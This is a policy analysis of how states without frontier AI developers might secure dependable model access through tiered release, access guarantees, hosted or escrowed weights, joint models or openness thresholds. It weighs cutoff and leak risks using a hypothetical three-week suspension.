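A country that depends entirely on foreign suppliers has little to contribute to an agreement on AI, because it cannot check what the suppliers tell it and has no model of its own to hold back in exchange for concessions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that cooperation requires institutions on both sides that can evaluate models and define risk thresholds in terms the other side understands. It finds that neither the United States nor China yet has a body with clear authority to do this. China's responsibilities are spread over many ministries and agencies, and the American testing process is voluntary and contested.

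China's growing attention to AI safety gives some support to the view that states become more willing to cooperate as their AI capabilities improve. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Beijing treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. Now that those models are close to the frontier, Chinese leaders talk about safety more prominently and have a reason to show foreign customers that they take it seriously. But Lu leaves open whether this is more than positioning, and it has not yet led China to limit model releases.

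Independent testing has produced firmer results. CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly measured Kimi K3's hacking ability, and each has compared Chinese open-weight models with American ones. The Kenyan or South Korean government, for example, therefore doesn't have to rely on Moonshot's claims about the model. If it had its own testers, it wouldn't have to rely on the US government's claims either. If institutes in several countries got the same result, a developer would find it harder to dismiss that result as political.

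Better testing also reduces the risk in the unilateralist's calculation. Five developers that are each wrong 5% of the time have a 23% chance of at least one mistaken release. If new national programmes raised the number of developers to ten, the chance would rise to 40% at the same error rate, but fall to 18% if better testing cut the error rate to 2%. Nobody knows which outcome is more likely. National programmes have so far been better at training small models than at testing for dangerous abilities, and apart from Apertus, the state models compared earlier had little published safety testing.

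A state can learn to test frontier models without learning to train them. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s but kept a seismic observatory that could detect other countries' underground tests. In 1976 it proposed an international group of experts, whose work became the basis for monitoring compliance with the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring stations have detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. A national AI institute with good testers could similarly help monitor other countries' models, and would cost far less than a frontier model.

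Publication of a model is easy to detect, unlike a secret nuclear test, because the files appear on a public website, but by then it is too late to prevent copying. Testers would therefore need access before release, which only the developer or its government can give. An adopting state could ask for this access as a condition of buying a company's services or supporting its standards. A single ministry has little leverage, but a group of states would have more. If those states pooled their programmes, they would also make one decision about publishing when they might otherwise have made several.

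## Ways to give states secure access without unrestricted release

Governments that rely on published weights would more readily accept limits on releasing the most capable models if they could get dependable access another way. Several arrangements might provide it, from a treaty to a jointly owned laboratory. For each, a government would want to know whether a foreign supplier can cut off access, whether anyone can still update the safeguards, whether a small state can afford it, and who has tried it.

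| Arrangement | Can a foreign supplier cut it off? | Can safeguards still be updated? | Can a small state afford it? | Who has tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Not a downloaded copy | Only where users never get the weights | Yes | Medical databases; Meta in 2023 |
| Access guarantee | Yes, but it breaks a promise | Yes | Yes | Mostly non-binding versions |
| Closed weights hosted at home | Depends who controls the key | Yes, if the state installs updates | A small service | Los Alamos, Singapore |
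| Escrow | Yes, until the state gets the weights | Not reliably after that | Yes, if it has the chips | Software buyers |
| Joint model | Not the model, but perhaps the chips | Yes, if the partners keep it closed | Only as a junior partner | Nobody at the frontier |
| Openness below a threshold | No | No | Yes | Most national programmes |

### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. They describe four levels of access:

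- Anyone can download the weights of most models.
- Only vetted researchers can download a frontier model that exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value.
- Other users can experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never gives them the raw weights.
- The developer withholds a model that it cannot release safely.

The vetted downloads follow the example of UK Biobank and an American database of genetic records, which give sensitive data only to approved scientists.

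A safety case, a method that Britain's AISI has developed, would provide the evidence for deciding how openly to share a model. The developer makes a precise claim, for example that a novice could not use the model to produce a known pathogen even after removing its refusals. It then presents test results and explains why they support the claim. A convincing case would move the model towards open download, and a failed test would move it towards the sandbox. This process works only before the model's weights are published.

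Özcan and colleagues want national AI institutes to set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would follow these standards and governments would turn them into policy. The researchers think formal international certification would be better but takes too long. The proposal is weakest when a developer disagrees with the institutes, because the developer still decides whether to release the model unless its government can forbid it.

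The vetted level is meant for scientists, so a ministry would need a separate category. The ministry would then have a copy that no supplier could switch off, but each new recipient is another possible source of a leak. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them for anyone to download.

Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without them. A state that wants such a model for cyber defence would need another way to access it.

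### Access guarantees

A government can leave the weights with the developer and negotiate a promise of continued service. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three ways a supplier can fail a country. The supplier can raise prices, which the country can resist by building systems that work with several companies' models. It can ration service when computing power runs short, so the country should buy from data centres in several places. Or it can cut the country off, a risk that Leicht thinks nobody can remove entirely.

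In many agreements with countries, AI companies promise much less than continued service. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Chile covers possible training for civil servants and help for start-ups, but it is non-binding and specifies no investment, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (2026).

The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June 2026. It lost that access days later because of the American order, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AISI reportedly also lost access while evaluating the models, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. Guaranteeing access for allied testers would have helped safety as well as sovereignty.

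Delegates at the G7 summit that month discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. No binding agreement followed, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). After Washington lifted the controls, Anthropic resumed plans to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026).

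No contract with the company would survive another such order, so only the US government could give a dependable guarantee. The closest it comes to offering one is the American AI exports programme, which bundles infrastructure, tools and models for allies and promises selected participants faster licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The same administration issued the order against Anthropic and initially exempted no allies from it.

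The order suggests that a guarantee should include exemptions agreed in advance. One of the order's legal grounds was a rule against diverting technology to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department used that rule to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide, which the law firm calls unprecedented. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain partners and their foreign employees. A treaty could name the hospitals, ministries and cyber agencies that would be exempt. Anthropic could recognise an agency's account even though it could not check every user's nationality.

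Mayer Brown also suggests that the department could publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, so that foreign customers would know which services they might lose. Even so, trade agreements usually let a government set aside its commitments for essential security interests, and a treaty on AI probably would too. A small state might do better to ask for a notice period than for a promise of permanent access.

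The memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and Carnegie considers a larger bargain, in which the United States offers assured access in return for safety and security commitments. This would be most useful for models too dangerous to publish. But it suits countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy resources, and the commitments would often matter more to the United States than to the other country.

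### Closed weights hosted inside the adopting state

A developer can also install a closed model on machines in the adopting state. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative carried the weights of o3 into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, according to *The classified frontier* (2026). The laboratory's classified computer has no outside connection, so nobody could download the model to it.

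Los Alamos belongs to the supplier state, but foreign governments have similar arrangements. Since August 2025, Google has sold a version of Gemini that runs in the customer's own data centre, without an internet connection if necessary. Singaporean government agencies were among the first users.

A developer can encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips running approved software can read them. The developer's power to cut off a hosted model then depends mostly on who controls the decryption key. If the chips need the developer's permission every day, the state is hardly better protected against a cutoff than it would be with an API, but if the state has a permanent key, the developer can never withdraw the model.

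A key that expires after a fixed period is a possible compromise. Suppose that each key lasts 90 days and the developer renews it every week. If an order stops the renewals, the state has at least this much service left:

90 − 7 = 83 days

That would have covered the 19-day shutdown in June, which was less than a quarter as long. The developer could still end the arrangement eventually, but it would need the state's help to switch the model off sooner in an emergency.

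The developer can send new filters and corrected versions, but the state has to install them. The developer also cannot see misuse in a data centre without an outside connection, so the contract would have to require the state to keep records and admit inspectors. Updates might also stop during a dispute. The June order required a licence for exports and for transfers within a foreign country. A ministry with its own working copy could perhaps have kept using it, but sharing the model with another ministry would have been legally risky.

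A state that hosts a restricted model would pay as much for chips as it would for an open-weight model of the same size, and it would also have to pay for tighter security. A small country can more easily host a model for a few hundred cyber analysts than for its whole health service.

### Weights in escrow

Software buyers have used escrow agreements for decades. The seller deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the buyer if the seller goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. A state could ask a developer to deposit a model's weights on similar terms, but there is no public example involving a frontier model.

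Governments have a precedent in nuclear fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot get fuel on the market. It was meant to assure countries of supply so that they would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also produce material for bombs. A reserve of model weights might similarly reduce states' interest in unrestricted release. But a government that receives weights can keep and copy them indefinitely, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel.

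This makes the release condition hard to write. If the agent waits 30 days, the state gets nothing during an interruption like the one in June. If it waits two days, a technical failure or a short legal dispute could trigger an irrevocable transfer. The agent would also have to receive every new version, or the state would get an outdated model.

Export law is a bigger obstacle. The June order covered transfers within a country, which would include an escrow agent in Switzerland giving American weights to a Swiss ministry. The customer state could store an encrypted copy in advance and leave only the key with the agent, but American rules generally require the same permission to hand over a key as to hand over what it unlocks. Escrow therefore protects a customer much better against a company's bankruptcy than against an order from the supplier state, unless that state agrees beforehand to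 allow the release.

### Models owned by several countries

Middle powers (states with substantial resources but no frontier developer of their own) could build a model together. Uppsala University (2026) proposes that they pool computing power, energy, talent and data. A small group could start by sharing costs, access and main decisions, and admit others later.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates what it would take to reach the frontier within about four years. Leicht warns that the figures may be off by a lot but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

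| Expense | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing companies' teams and technology | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers at the start | 25 |
| Power and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

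This comes to about $125 billion a year, and the total is over 400 times what Canada has promised to invest in Cohere. Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026 alone.

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely members. Britain, Japan and South Korea have much to contribute, but the US government could draw each away by offering investment and exemptions from export controls. The members would also need American chips. Leicht suggests protecting that supply by threatening to withhold European chipmaking machines, but this would use up one of the coalition's best bargaining tools. Leicht does not expect governments to attempt any of this and offers the plan partly to show how far current proposals fall short.

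A project led by the United States would avoid the fight over chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between the US and its allies, along with a rule barring states without certified safety regulation from importing advanced chips. This ties access to safety more firmly than the other proposals do, but it would also leave the allies dependent on the US, which issued the June order.

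A "third stack" would be broader than a joint model. It would include all the chips, data centres, models and applications behind an AI service, as an alternative to the American and Chinese stacks. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) argues that Europe should lead the effort, ideally with American participation, and calls it a formidable undertaking. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) says that no country besides America and China can control every layer, but argues that open components would let middle powers share the benefits. According to the Stanford memo, a third stack can work only if the members agree on common purchasing standards and buy together. Each would be tempted to accept a separate American deal instead.

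*Public AI is the new multilateralism* (Taylor and Tan, 2025) describes cooperation on a smaller scale, in which an international group of laboratories and cloud companies pooled computing power for Apertus. It compares the task ahead with the creation of Airbus. Airbus succeeded, but it began in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

The safety of a third stack depends largely on whether the partners publish their model's weights. If they released the weights of a frontier model, they could not recall them. Keeping the weights in their own data centres would let them patch or withdraw the model, and none of them would need a foreign company's permission to run it. However, a small state would probably have little say. Leicht would let countries outside the core group buy guaranteed access without full voting rights.

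### Openness below a danger threshold

Governments could leave small and specialised models fully open and hold back only the most capable. This would suit most national programmes, because a country can adapt a model to its own language, laws and records without having the strongest one. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report says Google's open-weight Gemma was chosen for the national model because sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer".

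The threshold would have to measure danger, and training compute is a poor substitute for that. Regulators would first decide which harms they want to prevent, and specialists do not always agree on that. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, from the National Academies of Sciences and RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the academies looked mainly at specialised design tools, while RAND looked mainly at general language models and thought the danger much more urgent. Regulators might set different thresholds depending on which report they relied on.

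Testers would then remove a model's refusals, fine-tune it for the dangerous task and leave a margin for improvements that others might make after release. AISI's simulated network attack can illustrate this. Suppose that regulators set the limit at 20 of the 32 steps and add five to every model's average score as a margin:

GLM-5.2: 11 + 5 = 16, so its developer may publish it

Kimi K3: 17 + 5 = 22, so its developer may not

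Without the margin, Kimi K3 would also have passed. The limit and the margin are invented. A real rule would need several tests, because a model might do badly on this one and still be dangerous in biology.

Regulators would have to review the limit regularly. They could raise it once defenders had fixed the weaknesses that a model could exploit, and lower it if people found ways to get more out of small models, though a lower limit would only affect later releases. They would also need new tests as developers learned to train for the old ones. The hardest case is when a foreign company publishes a model above the limit. If regulators raised the limit to match every such release, it would no longer restrain anyone, but if they never raised it, their own developers would lose users to a model that is already public.

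### A three-week suspension

A hypothetical state of ten million people uses a foreign company's models in its hospitals, tax administration and cyber defence agency. The company's government orders the company to suspend service, and the state regains access three weeks later.

| Arrangement | Hospitals and tax administration | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API contract | Lose the service | Loses the service |
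| Tiered release | Continue on an openly released model | Continues if it has a vetted download |
| Access guarantee | Continue if the supplier state honours it | The likeliest use to fall under a security exception |
| Hosted closed weights | Continue | Continues, perhaps without updates |
| Escrow | Return after the release and installation | May return too late to help |
| Joint model | Continue | Continues at the joint model's level |
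| Openness below a threshold | Continue | Continues with a weaker model |

The hospitals have the least time to react. If doctors use the model to summarise patients' records, the hospitals have to install and test a replacement before the suspension begins. The tax office can probably postpone some work for three weeks, unless the order arrives just before a filing deadline. Neither is likely to need a frontier model. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business tasks and advises middle powers to plan their exits from suppliers in advance.

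The cyber agency loses more because its advantage is temporary. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking, so a three-week interruption takes up between a tenth and a sixth of the time the agency has a better tool than anyone relying on downloaded models. It could repair many flaws in those weeks. The interruption is even worse if attackers are already using a stolen or jailbroken copy of the model.

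A combination of arrangements would therefore serve this state best. It could run a modest open-weight model on its own machines for the hospitals and tax office, and pay for a hosted frontier model, with a long-lasting key, only for the cyber agency. The hosted model would need far fewer chips than one that served the whole public sector. If no developer agreed to host a model on those terms, an access guarantee would be the next best choice for the agency, with the open-weight model as a fallback.

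### Whether conditional access is still dependence

Advocates of openness object that a state with conditional access still needs someone else's permission. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht replies that an outright cut-off would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' foreign business for a long time. That should deter a government from using one as a deliberate threat.

The threat of lost business did not prevent the June order. Leicht later wrote that the administration had acted for domestic security reasons and had not seriously considered the effects on allies. Such a threat cannot deter a government that isn't thinking about its foreign customers. The objection is therefore largely correct about ordinary contracts and about any treaty with a broad security exception.

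The threat of a cutoff is weaker if a hosted model keeps working for months after a dispute begins, because the state has time to negotiate or move to another supplier. If access did end, a state that also keeps a downloaded model would lose only the difference in quality between the two. It would still depend on a supplier for its most demanding work, just as states that rely on published weights depend on developers for their next model.

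### Whether hosted or escrowed weights would leak

Safety advocates worry that every additional copy gives thieves another target. The LLaMA leak supports this concern, as does a Mistral leak that more closely resembles private hosting. In January 2024, a model that Mistral had given to early customers appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of those customers had leaked it. Encryption in the chips would make this kind of leak harder, but a host government would have physical access to the machines, and researchers with such access have broken similar protections.

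A leak can do as much damage as publication, but it is not certain to happen. Suppose that 15 governments host a model and each has a 1% chance per year of losing it. The chance that at least one copy leaks within seven months is:

1 − 0.99^(15 × 7/12) ≈ 0.08

After seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability might exist anyway, so a later leak would matter less. With a single escrow agent, the chance of a leak over those seven months would be about 0.6%. Nobody has measured the 1% figure, and the true risk could be much higher if a ministry is poorly guarded or a foreign intelligence service is determined to get the model. At 10% per host, the chance of a leak would be about 60%, and hosting would offer little more protection than a delayed release.

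The number of hosts and the quality of their security therefore matter a lot. In November 2026, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and several other countries signed a declaration in which they promised to do more to protect sensitive AI technology from theft, as 박정민 of iNews24 (2026) reports. The signatories plan to set up working groups, which could agree on security standards that a country must meet before it hosts a frontier model. Such standards would encourage states to improve their security and give suppliers a reason to trust them.

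### Preparing for capabilities that spread anyway

If a model's weights leak or even one developer publishes them, states will need other defences. Özcan and colleagues recommend teams that watch for AI-assisted attacks, joint exercises with other countries, and incident reports that governments can compare. They also want closer control of laboratory equipment and dangerous materials, and better training for officials and people who run critical services. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. These measures help regardless of who released the model, and a small state can begin many of them without anyone's permission.

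The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows why a delay is not enough. It spread using a leaked attack tool that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, and the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. An access restriction that gives defenders four months will achieve little if hospitals again leave fixes uninstalled.

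The state in the example could find out which hospital machines no longer receive updates and disconnect them from the internet. It could also have its hospitals and tax office work without their usual AI model for one day a year. That exercise would prepare them for an attack or for a supplier suspending service, and would probably cost much less than any of the frontier access arrangements.

Preparation works less well in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop and distribute. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make an attack harder, though a supplier that ignores the rules could undermine the screening. So even a government that is ready for widely available hacking tools may have good reason to want the most dangerous biological capabilities kept out of published models.
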